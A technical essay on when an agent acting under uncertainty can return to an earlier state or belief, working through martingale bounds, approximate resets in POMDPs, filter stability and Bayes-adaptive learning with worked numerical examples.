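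The agent must also know that the wrong lever is harmless. If it assigns probability 0.01 to the wrong lever destroying the machine, trying one lever and then the other still works with probability 0.995 on average, which would satisfy Moldovan and Abbeel's condition at δ = 0.99. But without a test, the level of single-policy return falls back to 0.5, because in two unlikely states the first wrong pull destroys the machine.

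Whether the agent needs to see the machine depends on what the wrong lever does to a running machine. If it does nothing, just as it does nothing to a stopped one, the agent can pull left and then right without looking, and the machine will be running at the end. If the wrong lever stops a running machine, the same two pulls start and then stop a machine with type L wiring, while a machine with type R wiring starts only at the second pull. The machine runs at some point in both cases, but an agent that can't see it can't tell when.

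### A switch that passes through "off"

A light switch gives a simpler example of the same problem. The agent knows the switch is off, then knocks against it, which leaves it on or off with equal probability. Each press flips the switch, and the agent can't see the light.

If the agent presses once per step, the switch is off either right after the knock or after the first press, so single-policy return holds with p = 1 and a horizon of one press. But each press flips the switch, so the belief stays at one half. The switch is off with probability 0.5 whenever the agent stops, even if it presses for longer or stops at a random time. A return that ends with the switch off is therefore not even limit-sure.

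Single-policy return, Moldovan and Abbeel's H, and Asadi and colleagues' definition of reaching a target all count visits. In the unseen switch example, an agent can get a perfect score on such a count with only an even chance of leaving the light off.

One repair is to add a "stop" action that leads to a success state if the hidden state is the original one, and to a failure state otherwise. The probability of reaching the success state then measures how reliably the agent can return to the original state and stay there. For the switch, this probability is 0.5. The "commit" action in Asadi and colleagues' example already works this way, but the agent there can improve its chances by waiting because the hidden state moves in only one direction, whereas pressing the switch moves the hidden state back and forth.

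The agent can knowingly undo a press of the same switch even if it doesn't know the switch's position. A second press restores the original position, whichever it was. The agent's belief about the position stays at one half throughout, but after the second press the joint belief has all its weight on equal pairs, so known return holds with p = 1. The agent doesn't need to learn the position because it knows how its action changed it. After the knock, the agent knows the original position but not whether the switch moved.

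### Closing the gap

Chrpa and colleagues point out that when no single plan reverses an action from every state, a planner can divide the states into cases and look for one reverse plan per case. An agent that cannot see the state needs a test to find out which case it is in. The test need not identify the exact state. Even if the machine had a thousand possible wirings, the agent would only need to know which lever to pull. The agent can run the test after the action if the relevant fact survives, as the wiring does, but must run it before an action that erases the fact, such as overwriting a file.

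An agent can find the way back by trial and error, without a test that identifies the right action, if enough wrong attempts are harmless. If only one of ten levers restarts the machine and wrong pulls do nothing, the agent needs at most ten pulls, and 5.5 on average. If a second wrong pull permanently breaks the machine, the agent has only two attempts, and its chance of return is 0.2.

If a single plan works from every possible state, the agent needs neither tests nor trials. *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines uniform reversibility relative to a set of states, such as all conceivable states or only those the agent can reach from its starting point. One plan can cover a smaller set more easily. For an agent with a belief, the natural choice of set is the belief's support.

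Better controls can also provide such a routine. If the light had separate "on" and "off" buttons, pressing "off" would undo the knock whether the light is now on or off. This works because the agent knows that the light was off before the knock. If the agent did not know this, pressing "off" would erase the difference between the two possible original states and make known return impossible.

A designer can also restrict when the agent may act. In an example from Chrpa and colleagues, a truck that has driven from A to B can return through C. This plan works from every state in the original model, but it can fail if trucks may enter only free locations, because C may be occupied. If the planner allows the trip only when C is free, the single reverse plan works again. The agent has to check C before it leaves, and the plan is guaranteed to work only if nothing else moves into C while the truck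 is away.

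## Proofs: when an agent can and cannot return to an earlier belief

Testing the two-lever machine before pulling a lever changes the agent's belief but not the wiring. Whether the agent can return to its earlier belief depends mostly on whether the hidden state can change. If the state is fixed, the chance of return has a simple upper limit that holds for every policy. If the state changes at random, the agent may only have to wait. The theorems behind these results are standard in probability theory, but their application to belief return has not been published.

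### A hidden state that never changes

Suppose the hidden state is static, like the machine's wiring or an unknown rule of the environment. Nothing moves it, so the sum in the update formula is just b(s), and the new belief after action a and observation o is

b′(s) = O(s, a, o) × b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

Before the observation arrives, the expected new probability of s is the average of b′(s) over the possible observations, each weighted by Pr(o | a, b). The weights cancel the division:

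Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) × b′(s) = b(s) × Σₒ O(s, a, o) = b(s)

A quantity is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. The calculation works for every action, so each state's probability is a martingale under any policy. The agent can choose a test that will change its belief a lot or a little, but it can't choose one that it expects to push the belief toward a particular state.

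If a martingale that never goes below zero starts at z, the probability that it ever reaches a higher level u is at most z ÷ u. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) states this result as Ville's maximal inequality. For example, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) point out in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that someone who updates correctly has at most a 5% chance of moving from 5% to 100%.

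Now suppose an observation has moved the agent from belief b₀ to belief b₁. To return to b₀, the agent must again give every state its old probability. If the probability of s has fallen, it has to climb from b₁(s) back to b₀(s), and the chance of that is at most b₁(s) ÷ b₀(s). This holds for every state, so the state that lost the largest share of its probability sets the limit:

Pr(ever returning to b₀) ≤ the smallest value of b₁(s) ÷ b₀(s)

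where s ranges over the states with b₀(s) > 0.

Bayes' rule shows when the limit is exact. At the moment of return, the agent gives s probability b₀(s). So among all the futures in which it returns, s is the true state in a share b₀(s) of them. The probability that s is true and the agent returns is therefore b₀(s) × Pr(return), but it is also b₁(s) × Pr(return | s). Setting the two equal gives

Pr(return) = (b₁(s) ÷ b₀(s)) × Pr(return | s)

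The limit is exact if the agent is certain to return whenever the state that lost the largest share is the true one.

Both beliefs sum to one, so if b₁ differs from b₀, some state has lost probability. The smallest ratio is then below one, so no policy can undo an informative observation with certainty. If the observation has ruled out a state, the ratio is zero and the agent can never return, as happened after one look at the glued coin.

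Returning approximately to an earlier belief is only slightly easier than returning exactly. Two beliefs at ℓ₁ distance ε differ by at most ε/2 in the probability of any one state, so the ratio becomes b₁(s) ÷ (b₀(s) − ε/2). If the agent has ruled out a state that used to have probability 0.3, its belief will always be at least 0.6 away from the old one in ℓ₁ distance.

### A test that is right 80% of the time

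Suppose the test for the two-lever machine is right 80% of the time instead of 90%, again with independent errors. One report of "L" moves the agent from even odds to a belief of 0.8 for L and 0.2 for R. The ratios of the new belief to the old are 1.6 for L and 0.4 for R, so the chance of ever returning to 0.5 is at most 0.4.

A separate calculation using log-odds gives the same number. The log-odds of L are ln(P(L)/P(R)). Each report of "L" adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the log-odds, and each report of "R" subtracts the same amount. The belief therefore moves along a line of equally spaced points, and after the first report it is one step from where it started.

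Let r be the chance that an agent that keeps testing ever gets one step back toward the start. If the wiring is L, the next report is wrong with probability 0.2, which takes the agent back at once. Otherwise the agent is two steps away from that point and has to get one step back twice. So r = 0.2 + 0.8r², which has solutions 1/4 and 1. Here r is 1/4, because correct reports outnumber wrong ones and move the belief away from the start. If the wiring is R, then r = 0.8 + 0.2r², and the only solution that is a probability is 1. The overall chance is 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so the limit is exact.

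Most of this chance comes from the next few reports. The agent returns to 0.5 after one more report with probability 0.32, within three with probability 0.371, and within five with probability 0.388.

De la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the gap between Ville's limit and the true probability. For a martingale that starts at 1 and a level u above 1, they prove that

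1 = u × Pr(reaching u by step N) + overshoot + remainder

The overshoot is the expected amount by which the martingale jumps past u. The remainder is the expected value, at step N, of the paths that have not reached u. (Their version has a fourth term for processes that drift downward, which is zero for a martingale.) In the test, the probability of R has to rise from 0.2 to 0.5, so u = 2.5. Whenever it reaches 0.5 it lands there exactly, so there is no overshoot. The remainder here equals the chance that the agent has still not returned if the wiring is R. After one more report the identity is 1 = 2.5 × 0.32 + 0.2. The remainder shrinks to 0.072 after three reports and 0.031 after five, and tends to zero, leaving 1 = 2.5 × 0.4.

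We can also work out the limit before the agent knows what the test will report. By the update formula, b₁(s) ÷ b₀(s) equals O(s, a, o) ÷ Pr(o | a, b₀). Averaging the limit over the possible observations gives

Σₒ (the smallest O(s, a, o) over the states with b₀(s) > 0)

This sum measures how much the observations from different states overlap. It depends on the support of the old belief but not on the probabilities in it. For a test with two states and accuracy q, the sum is 2(1 − q), which is 0.4 when q = 0.8, 0.3 when q = 0.85 (as in the tiger problem), and 0.02 when q = 0.99.

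The agent's earlier belief affects which report is harder to undo. Suppose the agent begins with a belief of 0.9 in L. A report of "L" raises this to 0.973, and the chance of returning to 0.9 is 0.27. A report of "R" lowers it to 0.692, and the chance of returning is 0.77. The effect of a surprising report is thus more likely to be undone than the effect of an expected one.

The limit can be far above the true probability if the belief moves in uneven jumps. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a politician wins an election only by getting through three weeks without a gaffe, with a 50% chance of a gaffe each week. An observer's belief in a win starts at 1/8 and rises to 1/4, 1/2 and then 1 with each clean week. Any gaffe sends it to 0. After the first clean week, the limit on the probability of returning to 1/8 is 6/7, but the true probability is zero, because the belief can only rise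 or drop directly to 0.

In another of their examples, two politicians take turns, each turn carries a 1/4 chance of a gaffe, and the first to make one loses. If the campaign is long, the observer gives the first politician a probability of winning of about 3/7 before his turn and about 4/7 after he gets through it. If his opponent also gets through her turn, which has probability 3/4, the belief returns to about 3/7. The limit on the probability of return is also 3/4, so the limit is exact in this example.

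### How often a belief can go back and forth

Augenblick and Rabin prove a related result about whole sequences of beliefs. For a yes-or-no question where π is the probability of "yes", they define movement as the sum of the squared changes in π, and uncertainty as π(1 − π). For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the source of the evidence. The proof is that when π changes to π′, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is (2π − 1)(π − π′), which has an expected value of zero because π is a martingale. They extend the result to any number of states by summing movement and uncertainty over the states.

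They illustrate it with two reports from a test that is 75% accurate, starting from a belief of 0.5. With probability 3/8 the reports disagree. The belief then moves to 0.75 or 0.25 and back to 0.5, so the movement is 0.125 and the uncertainty ends where it began. With probability 5/8 the reports agree, the movement is 0.085, and the uncertainty falls by 0.16. Movement and the fall in uncertainty both average 0.1. A belief can therefore return to its starting point, but these cases must be balanced by others in which uncertainty falls by more than the movement.

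If the agent eventually learns the answer, its total expected movement equals its initial uncertainty, which is never more than 0.25. With the 80% test, each round trip from 0.5 starts and ends with a jump of 0.3, so it adds at least 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 of movement. The agent can therefore expect at most 0.25 ÷ 0.18, or about 1.4, round trips. The return probability gives a sharper answer of 0.67 expected round trips, since the chance of at least k round trips is 0.4ᵏ. However, an observer who sees only the beliefs can use Augenblick and Rabin's result about movement without knowing anything about the tests.

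### Agents that learn the rules

Unknown rules are the most common kind of static hidden state. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the agent sees the physical state but has only a belief about the transition function T. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual version, which represents this belief with counts. Each state and action has one count for each possible next state, and the predicted probability of a next state is its count divided by the total for that state and action. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over unknown probabilities. Each time the agent sees a transition, it adds one to the matching count.

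The counts never go down, so no belief recurs. For example, a robot pushes a door without knowing how often it will open. The robot starts with counts of 1 for success and 1 for failure, so it considers every probability of opening equally likely. It pushes, gets through, and returns to its starting place by another route, but its counts are now 2 and 1, and further pushes only increase them. *Learning is planning* (2012) describes the same structure in terms of histories, where each new belief state is the previous one with the latest transition added.

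The limit on return leads to the same conclusion. Before the push, the robot assigns probability δ to the hypothesis that the door's chance of opening is below δ, where δ is a small number. After one success, it assigns that hypothesis probability δ². The chance of return is at most the ratio of the second probability to the first, which is δ. Since δ can be as small as we like, the chance of return is zero.

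The robot can still return to its old prediction. If its second push fails, the counts are 2 and 2, and it again expects the door to open half the time. But its belief differs from the original one, because the robot now reacts less to new evidence. One more success would raise its prediction to 3/5, whereas a success at the start raised it to 2/3.

Whether a belief can recur depends on how many environments the agent considers possible. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) assumes a finite list of candidate environments. If the robot knows that the door opens either 80% or 20% of the time, a success followed by a failure restores its original belief exactly. The door is then equivalent to an 80% test, with a return probability of 0.4. The count-based belief rules out any return, but an agent with a short list of candidate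 environments may well return to its original belief.

Arumugam and Singh also define an information horizon, the first time step by which the agent is sure to have identified the true environment, whichever policy it follows. From then on, its actions no longer change its belief about the rules, so they make no changes to that belief that would need undoing. The horizon can be infinite, as it is for the robot with two theories, because any finite run of successes and failures is possible under both theories.

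An agent can learn the most from an action that returns it to the same physical state. Lecture slides from PRISM, a software tool for checking probabilistic models, give an example with five equally likely theories about water currents: no current, or one flowing north, south, east or west. The agent tries to move up and ends up where it started. Only the southward current makes this possible, so the other four theories drop to probability zero. The agent is back in its original physical state but can never regain its old belief. With probability 0.88, the agent instead arrives where it meant to go, and all five theories remain possible with slightly different probabilities. The overlap formula gives an upper limit of 0.8 on the chance of returning to the original belief after this one move.

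If the physical state is hidden too, the agent doesn't know which count to increase. Ross and colleagues show that its belief becomes a weighted mixture of count tables, one for each sequence of states that may have occurred. The total count in every table increases with each step, but the belief about the rules may stay the same. Suppose the robot pushes the door without finding out whether it opened. Its counts are now either 2 and 1 or 1 and 2, with equal probability. If x is the unknown probability of opening, the first pair of counts has density 2x and the second has density 2(1 − x). Their average is 1 for every x, so the robot's belief about x is the same as before the push.

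### A hidden state that changes

Suppose now that the hidden state can flip between L and R with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent assigns probability 0.8 to L and stops looking. After one step, its belief in L is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The expected next belief no longer equals the current one, so the martingale argument fails.

Each step multiplies the distance between the belief and 0.5 by 0.8. After k steps the distance is 0.3 × 0.8ᵏ, which first drops below 0.01 at the 16th step. The agent can therefore return with certainty to within 0.01 of its old belief, which no policy can do if the state is static. Waiting never returns the belief to exactly 0.5 unless the flip probability is one half, as when the agent shakes the coin in the box.

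| Probability of a flip at each step | Steps until a belief of 0.8 is within 0.01 of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 0.01 | 169 |
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 16 |
| 1 | never |

As the last row shows, the change has to be random. If the state is certain to flip at every step, the belief alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, because the agent can calculate the effect of each flip.

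By waiting, the agent loses its knowledge of the present state. Its belief about the state at the time of the test is still 0.8, since that past state cannot change. The joint belief over original and current states keeps this information, and the limit for static states still applies to it.

Waiting also moves the belief only toward 0.5. If the agent believed L with probability 0.9 and a report lowered this to 0.7, waiting cannot bring it back to 0.9. With an infallible look, the agent can return by looking at every step until it sees L, which will eventually happen because the state keeps flipping. Its belief is then 1, and after one step without looking it is exactly 0.9. In a static world, by contrast, an infallible look makes the old belief permanently unreachable.

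In *Remote Tracking with State-Dependent Sensing in Pull-Based Systems*, Tian, Zakeri and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for a monitoring system. A receiver tracks something, such as a vehicle in a factory, that moves at random among a finite number of states. At each step, the receiver can request a reading from one of several sensors. The sensor may fail to detect the vehicle, with a probability that depends on where the vehicle is, and the message may get lost on the way. A successful reading gives the true state and resets the receiver's belief to certainty. After a lost message, the receiver updates its belief using only the vehicle's known pattern of movement. After a report of failed detection, it also shifts the belief toward places that the sensor covers badly.

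This problem has infinitely many beliefs, so Tian and colleagues restrict the receiver to a finite set of them. The set contains every belief that can arise within K failed readings after a successful one. If a longer run of failures produces a belief outside the set, they replace it with the nearest one inside. They then prove that the restricted belief MDP is communicating, which means that the receiver has a positive chance of reaching any belief in the set from any other. Their proof uses a receiver that picks its actions at random. From any starting belief, a reading may succeed and make the receiver certain of the vehicle's state. The vehicle may then move to the state that the target belief begins from, and another reading may succeed there. The right sequence of failed readings may then produce the target belief.

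Because the set is finite and the receiver has a positive chance of reaching any belief in it from any other, a receiver that keeps trying will return to that belief with probability one. This conclusion does not require the replacement step, because the belief after a successful reading does not depend on the earlier belief, even if that belief was outside the set.

The proof requires that the vehicle can get from any state to any other and that in every state some sensor has a chance of detecting it. The receiver's original belief may also lie outside the set. Suppose that, for the state that flips with probability 0.1, readings are either perfect or lost. After a perfect reading of L, the belief falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.82, 0.756 and so on toward 0.5 with each lost reading. A receiver that began with a belief of 0.8 can repeatedly come within 0.02 of it but will never return to it exactly.

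### Perfect memory and correct updating

All of these proofs assume that the agent remembers everything and updates by Bayes' rule from a correct starting belief. If the agent forgets a report, or someone deletes its record of the report, its belief can return directly to 0.5 even if the hidden state is static.

The starting belief matters because the return probability is an average over what the agent considers possible. After a report of "L" from the 80% test, the chance of return is 1/4 if the wiring is L and 1 if it is R. The average, 0.4, is right only if the wiring is L in 80% of such cases. If almost all machines have type R wiring and the agent doesn't know this, it will return to its earlier belief after nearly every report of "L".

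People often break the updating rule. Augenblick and Rabin applied their result to more than three thousand forecasters of geopolitical events and found that beliefs moved 20% more than uncertainty fell. In their analysis, excess movement means that beliefs tend to drift back toward 0.5, so such a forecaster may return to 0.5 more often than the limit allows. De la Peña and colleagues give a version of the limit that allows for upward drift by adding the expected total drift to the starting value. If the probability of R starts at 0.2 and is expected to drift upward by 0.05 in total before the return, the limit rises from 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 to (0.2 + 0.05) ÷ 0.5 = 0.5.

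Language models can err in the opposite direction. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a second model rate how strongly a language model believed a statement at the start and end of its reasoning, then measured whether the first rating predicted the change. If the model updates correctly, the first rating should not predict the change. In forecasting questions, debates about values and reviews of academic papers, models such as GPT-4o tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. A belief that drifts this way is less likely to return to 0.5 than the martingale calculation implies. The ratings are based on what models express in text, which may differ from what they represent internally.

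Better models may come closer to the assumption. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared language models from five families, using versions with only their initial training on text, and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. However, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that this consistency declined over long interactions. The decline would matter little for the 80% test, since four fifths of the chance of return comes with the next report. It would matter more for a model that must track a slowly changing state, where the old uncertainty takes 169 steps to return at a flip probability of 0.01.

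## Proofs: resetting the average belief without resetting the agent's own

An agent that remembers everything may never regain an earlier belief, but a learner often doesn't need to. To compare two policies fairly, it has to test both from the same mix of hidden states, but it doesn't have to know which state each test starts in. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2005) proves that an agent can approximately recreate the same mix without an external reset. The learner gets one uninterrupted run of experience in an unknown POMDP, with no simulator.

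Even-Dar and colleagues assume only that the POMDP is connected, meaning that for any two states s and s′, some policy has a positive chance of reaching s′ from s. They write in their abstract that an approximate reset "always exists in every POMDP", but their proof depends on this assumption. A machine that is destroyed by pulling the wrong lever is not connected, because nothing leads out of the destroyed state. A machine with fixed wiring is not connected either, because no policy turns type L into type R.

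In a connected POMDP with finitely many states, an agent that acts at random visits every state infinitely often with probability one. Single-policy return therefore holds with p = 1 for every action and every belief, if there is no time limit. The theorem instead concerns how well an agent can remove the influence of its starting point.

### The approximate reset

A homing strategy H is a way of acting that makes the starting point matter less. Let H_E(B) be the agent's expected belief after k homing actions from a starting belief B, averaged over everything that can happen during those actions. H is an (ε, k)-approximate reset if, for every two starting beliefs B₁ and B₂,

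‖H_E(B₁) − H_E(B₂)‖₁ ≤ ε

The ℓ₁ distance between two beliefs is at most 2, so a reset with ε = 1/2 is crude, but repetition improves it. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that ℓ rounds of an (ε, k) reset make an (ε^ℓ, kℓ) reset.

The proof uses the fact that the expected belief from B is the average of the expected beliefs from the individual states. Two beliefs at distance d share 1 − d/2 of their probability. The shared part leads to the same result, so any difference comes from the remaining d/2, and the definition limits it to ε × d/2. Each round after the first multiplies the distance by at most ε/2, half the factor in the published lemma. With ε = 1/2, the distance after five rounds is below 0.032 by the lemma and below 0.002 by the sharper bound.

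Because every round shrinks the distances between beliefs, exactly one belief B_H satisfies H_E(B_H) = B_H, and the expected belief approaches it from any starting belief. The learner does not choose B_H and does not need to know it.

### Why a random walk is enough

To show that a homing strategy always exists in a connected POMDP, Even-Dar and colleagues let the agent choose its actions at random. Such an agent can get from any state to any other, but the times at which it can be in a given state may depend on where it started. For example, if every action switches the hidden state between 1 and 2, an agent that starts in state 1 and one that starts in state 2 are never in the same state at the same time.

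The remedy is a fictitious "stay" action. When the homing strategy picks it, the agent takes no real action and moves on to the next pick. In the alternating example, suppose the strategy picks "act" or "stay" with equal probability. After one pick, the state is equally likely to be 1 or 2, whichever it was before, so the reset is exact. In general, random actions mixed with "stay" satisfy the conditions of a standard theorem on Markov chains, so the distribution of the hidden state converges to the same limit from every start. Any k large enough to bring the remaining distance below 1/2 is then sufficient.

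That k can be very large. Suppose two rooms share a door with a code of 20 binary digits, and a wrong digit means starting the code again. Pressing keys at random takes about two million presses on average to open the door, and until then the agent's starting room still matters. An agent that knows the code can home much faster by tossing a coin and changing rooms only on heads. Even-Dar and colleagues note that prior knowledge may provide a better reset than the random walk.

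### Alternating between trials and homing

Their simpler algorithm works in phases t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase t, the learner tries every policy that depends only on the last t observations. It runs each policy for t steps, homes, and repeats this until it has a reliable estimate of the policy's average reward. It then uses the best policy, still homing after every t steps, because it has tested that policy only from near B_H and only for t steps.

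Each run begins with an empty history, so the policy ignores everything the agent saw earlier. Therefore, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, starting from a distribution within ε of B_H instead of from B_H itself changes the expected reward per step by at most ε.

Homing takes time away from earning reward, but its share of the agent's time falls. Suppose one round of a crude reset with ε = 1/2 takes 10 actions, and the learner wants an accuracy of 1/t in phase t. In phase 100 it needs seven rounds, so it homes for 70 actions after every 100 steps. In phase 10,000 it needs 14 rounds, or 140 actions after every 10,000 steps. The learner also makes each period of use long enough to outweigh all the time before it and the next round of trials. With probability one, its average reward converges to the best any policy can achieve.

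This method is impractical because, even with two actions and two observations, there are more than four billion policies that depend only on the last five observations. Even-Dar and colleagues give a second algorithm, which takes random actions after homing, estimates how likely each observation is after each history, and plans with those estimates. The number of steps it needs is exponential in the time an optimal policy takes to get close to its long-run average reward, but polynomial in the homing time and in the numbers of actions and observations. They emphasize that the number of steps does not depend on the number of hidden states, but the homing time can, as the door code shows.

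The learner keeps its estimates from one run to the next. If we treated the unknown rules as part of the hidden state, the larger POMDP would not be connected, and no homing strategy could reset that part.

### The average belief and the agent's own

H_E(B) averages over everything the agent might observe, but the agent observes only one of these possibilities. Suppose a homing action moves the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, and the agent sees which room it has entered. From any start, the average belief is one half for each room, so this is a perfect reset with ε = 0 and k = 1. But after the action the agent is certain which room it is in, so its own belief is at ℓ₁ distance 1 from the average, however many times it repeats the action.

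The average of the agent's possible beliefs is the probability distribution of the hidden state. It is the right belief for an outsider who knows how the agent homes but sees none of its observations or random picks. In the alternating example, this outsider gives each state probability one half after the first pick. But an agent that knew its starting state and remembers whether it picked "act" or "stay" still knows the state exactly. If it forgot its pick, its own belief would become the average belief.

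Even-Dar and colleagues trace the idea of homing to Rivest and Schapire's 1993 work on learning finite automata, where it gave exact resets. In a deterministic automaton, each input fixes the next state and the output. A homing sequence is a fixed series of inputs whose outputs identify the final state. For example, suppose a button moves a machine from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and a light is on only in A. Two presses are a homing sequence:

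| Light after the two presses | Final state |
|---|---|
| Off, off | C |
| Off, on | A |
| On, off | B |

A learner that sees "off, off" a hundred times has a hundred exact starts from C. In this example the agent's own belief becomes certain, even though the final state still depends on where the machine began. An approximate reset makes the distribution of the final state nearly independent of the start, but the agent's own belief can be almost anything.

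### An average that forgets and a belief that does not

In the two-room example, the agent's belief stops depending on its starting belief. *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models* (Mehta, 2026) gives an example, originally due to Kaijser, where the dependence remains. Four hidden states form a ring. At each step, the state stays the same or moves to the next one with equal probability, and the agent learns only whether the state's number is odd or even. The average belief quickly stops depending on the starting belief, and after ten steps it is within 0.04 of one quarter for each state.

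The agent's own belief loses no information, because every move switches the state between odd and even, so the agent sees each move. Suppose the state is odd, and one agent gives state 1 probability 0.9 and state 3 probability 0.1, while another gives each state probability 0.5. After one move, the first agent gives state 2 probability 0.9 and state 4 probability 0.1, while the second gives each of these states probability 0.5. Their beliefs stay equally far apart however long they watch.

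In *Asymptotic Stability of the Wonham Filter*, Baxendale, Chigansky and Liptser work through a continuous-time version and list the belief after each move. After four moves, the belief is exactly what it was at the start. Because the state keeps moving, the belief returns with probability one, even though it never forgets the prior.

The example also disproves David Blackwell's 1957 conjecture that if the hidden state can get from anywhere to anywhere, the agent's beliefs have only one possible long-run distribution. In the ring, an agent that is certain of the state stays certain forever, and one that is split between two opposite states stays split. In both cases, the beliefs average to one quarter for each state. *A Complete Solution to Blackwell's Unique Ergodicity Problem for Hidden Markov Chains* (Chigansky and van Handel, 2010) explains why the conjecture is false and shows that,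 with finitely many states, the long-run distribution is unique exactly when some runs of observations can make the belief almost independent of where it started.

A slightly worse sensor changes the outcome on the ring. Mehta notes that the two agents' beliefs do converge if every observation has some positive probability in every state, however small. Occasional misreadings then prevent the agents from counting the moves reliably, so they forget their priors.

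### Beliefs that merge

Beliefs merge if agents with different priors end up with nearly the same belief after taking the same actions and receiving the same observations. Filtering researchers call this filter stability. It can happen because the starting point's effect on the hidden state fades over time, or because the observations are informative enough to correct a wrong prior.

*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) proves a strong result of the second kind. It calls a POMDP γ-observable if any two beliefs at ℓ₁ distance d predict distributions of the next observation that are at least γd apart. The 80% test of the two-lever machine has γ = 0.6. If one agent starts from the right belief and another from a uniform one, the expected distance between their beliefs shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, whatever the policy.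 The result requires no assumption about how the hidden state moves, so it also covers static states.

Suppose the machine's wiring is type R, and two agents begin by giving type L probability 0.5 and 0.9. They see the same reports from the 80% test:

| Lead of "R" reports over "L" reports | First agent's belief in L | Second agent's belief in L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
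| 3 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The beliefs merge at a point far from where either began, so merging doesn't return an agent to its earlier belief. The first agent's chance of returning to even odds after one report is still at most 0.4.

One observation can also push the beliefs apart, as in the table, where the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.49 after the first report. The proof therefore has to work with averages. Golowich and colleagues measure disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₛ b(s) ln(b(s)/b′(s)), where b is the right belief and b′ the wrong one. A change in the hidden state cannot increase this divergence. An observation reduces it, on average, by the divergence between the two agents' predictions of that observation.

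If 0.5 is the right belief and 0.9 the wrong one, the divergence starts at 0.511. A report of "L" lowers it to 0.244 and a report of "R" raises it to 0.516, for an average of 0.380. The reduction of 0.131 is the divergence between their predictions for "L", which are 0.5 and 0.74. On its own, this argument gives only a polynomial rate, because the guaranteed reduction shrinks faster than the divergence. Golowich and colleagues reach the exponential rate by also considering how much the divergence varies between observations.

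*Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), by the same three researchers, extends the result to any wrong prior that gives every state at least a fraction φ of its correct probability. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/φ. The prior must not rule out any possible state, because an agent that gives the true state probability zero will never correct this, however good its sensors are.

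Merging helps with planning because an agent can then act on its recent observations and ignore the rest, but it isn't always necessary. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) requires only that, in every state, a guess based on the latest observation has at least some fixed chance of being right. In the ring, an agent that picks at random between the two states that fit the observation is right half the time. Over ten steps, at least one guess is right with probability 0.999, although the agent cannot tell which. Dobson and colleagues show how to plan with a probability distribution over when the last right guess occurred, even if the belief depends on the entire history.

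### The Doeblin condition

Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, define a reset for the agent's own belief. They study games between two players who cannot see the state, and a POMDP is the case with one player. Their Doeblin condition, adapted from a classical condition on Markov chains, requires that for every ε > 0 there are a number of steps m and a probability δ > 0 such that:

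for every policy there is a belief b̄ with Pr(‖Bₘ − b̄‖₁ ≤ ε) ≥ δ from every starting belief

where Bₘ is the agent's belief after m steps. The two-room example satisfies this with δ = 1/2, if b̄ is certainty about the first room. The average belief of one half would not do as b̄, since the agent never comes near it. The ring fails the condition, because an agent that is certain of the state and one that is torn between two opposite states never come close to the same belief.

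The belief b̄ need not be one the agent has held before. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the two hidden states can be read as a working machine and a broken one that can never be repaired. At each step, a working machine breaks with probability one half and gives off a signal when it does. A broken machine gives off the same signal half the time. The signal therefore arrives with probability one half from any belief, and it makes the agent certain that the machine is broken, so the condition holds. The average belief also resets, because the probability that the machine still works halves at every step. An approximate reset can thus exist without connectedness, and it may lead to a state the agent can never leave.

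### Repeatable trials, wrong priors and restoration

The examples show that the properties are distinct. In the ring example, the earlier belief is one the agent holds after seeing whether the state is odd or even.

| Example | Average belief forgets the start | Different priors merge | Agent can be sure of regaining its earlier belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random room, seen on arrival | Yes | Yes | No, if it was one half |
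| Ring with a perfect odd-or-even sensor | Yes | No | Yes, after four moves |
| Fixed wiring with an 80% test | No | Yes | No |
| Machine that breaks for good | Yes | Yes | No, if it was certain that the machine works |

A designer who wants repeatable trials, for example to compare two control programs on a robot that nobody resets, needs only the average belief to stop depending on the start. The designer should first check that the world has no traps, because if a trap is reachable from everywhere, an agent that homes at random for long enough will end up in it. A shelf like the one in Shaik and Venkataraman's experiment can remove such a trap before the trials begin.

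Merging protects an agent against a wrong prior, but it doesn't undo what the agent did while its belief was wrong. The Gemini CLI assistant could have corrected its belief about the folder by listing the directory's contents after the move commands, but the overwritten files would still have been lost.

To know that it has restored the hidden state, an agent needs a joint belief over original and current states that puts all its weight on pairs where the two are equal. Merging can make this harder. An agent that knows the original state and one that does not are two agents with different priors, so once their beliefs have merged, knowing the original state no longer helps to predict the current one. The agent can then be sure the two states are equal only if it is certain of both. In the ring, where beliefs never merge, an agent that has counted four moves knows that the state is back where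 it was, even if it has no idea which state that is. With a noisy sensor it loses count, so it needs to know what the original state was.

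## Decision theory: what is lost when an earlier belief cannot be regained

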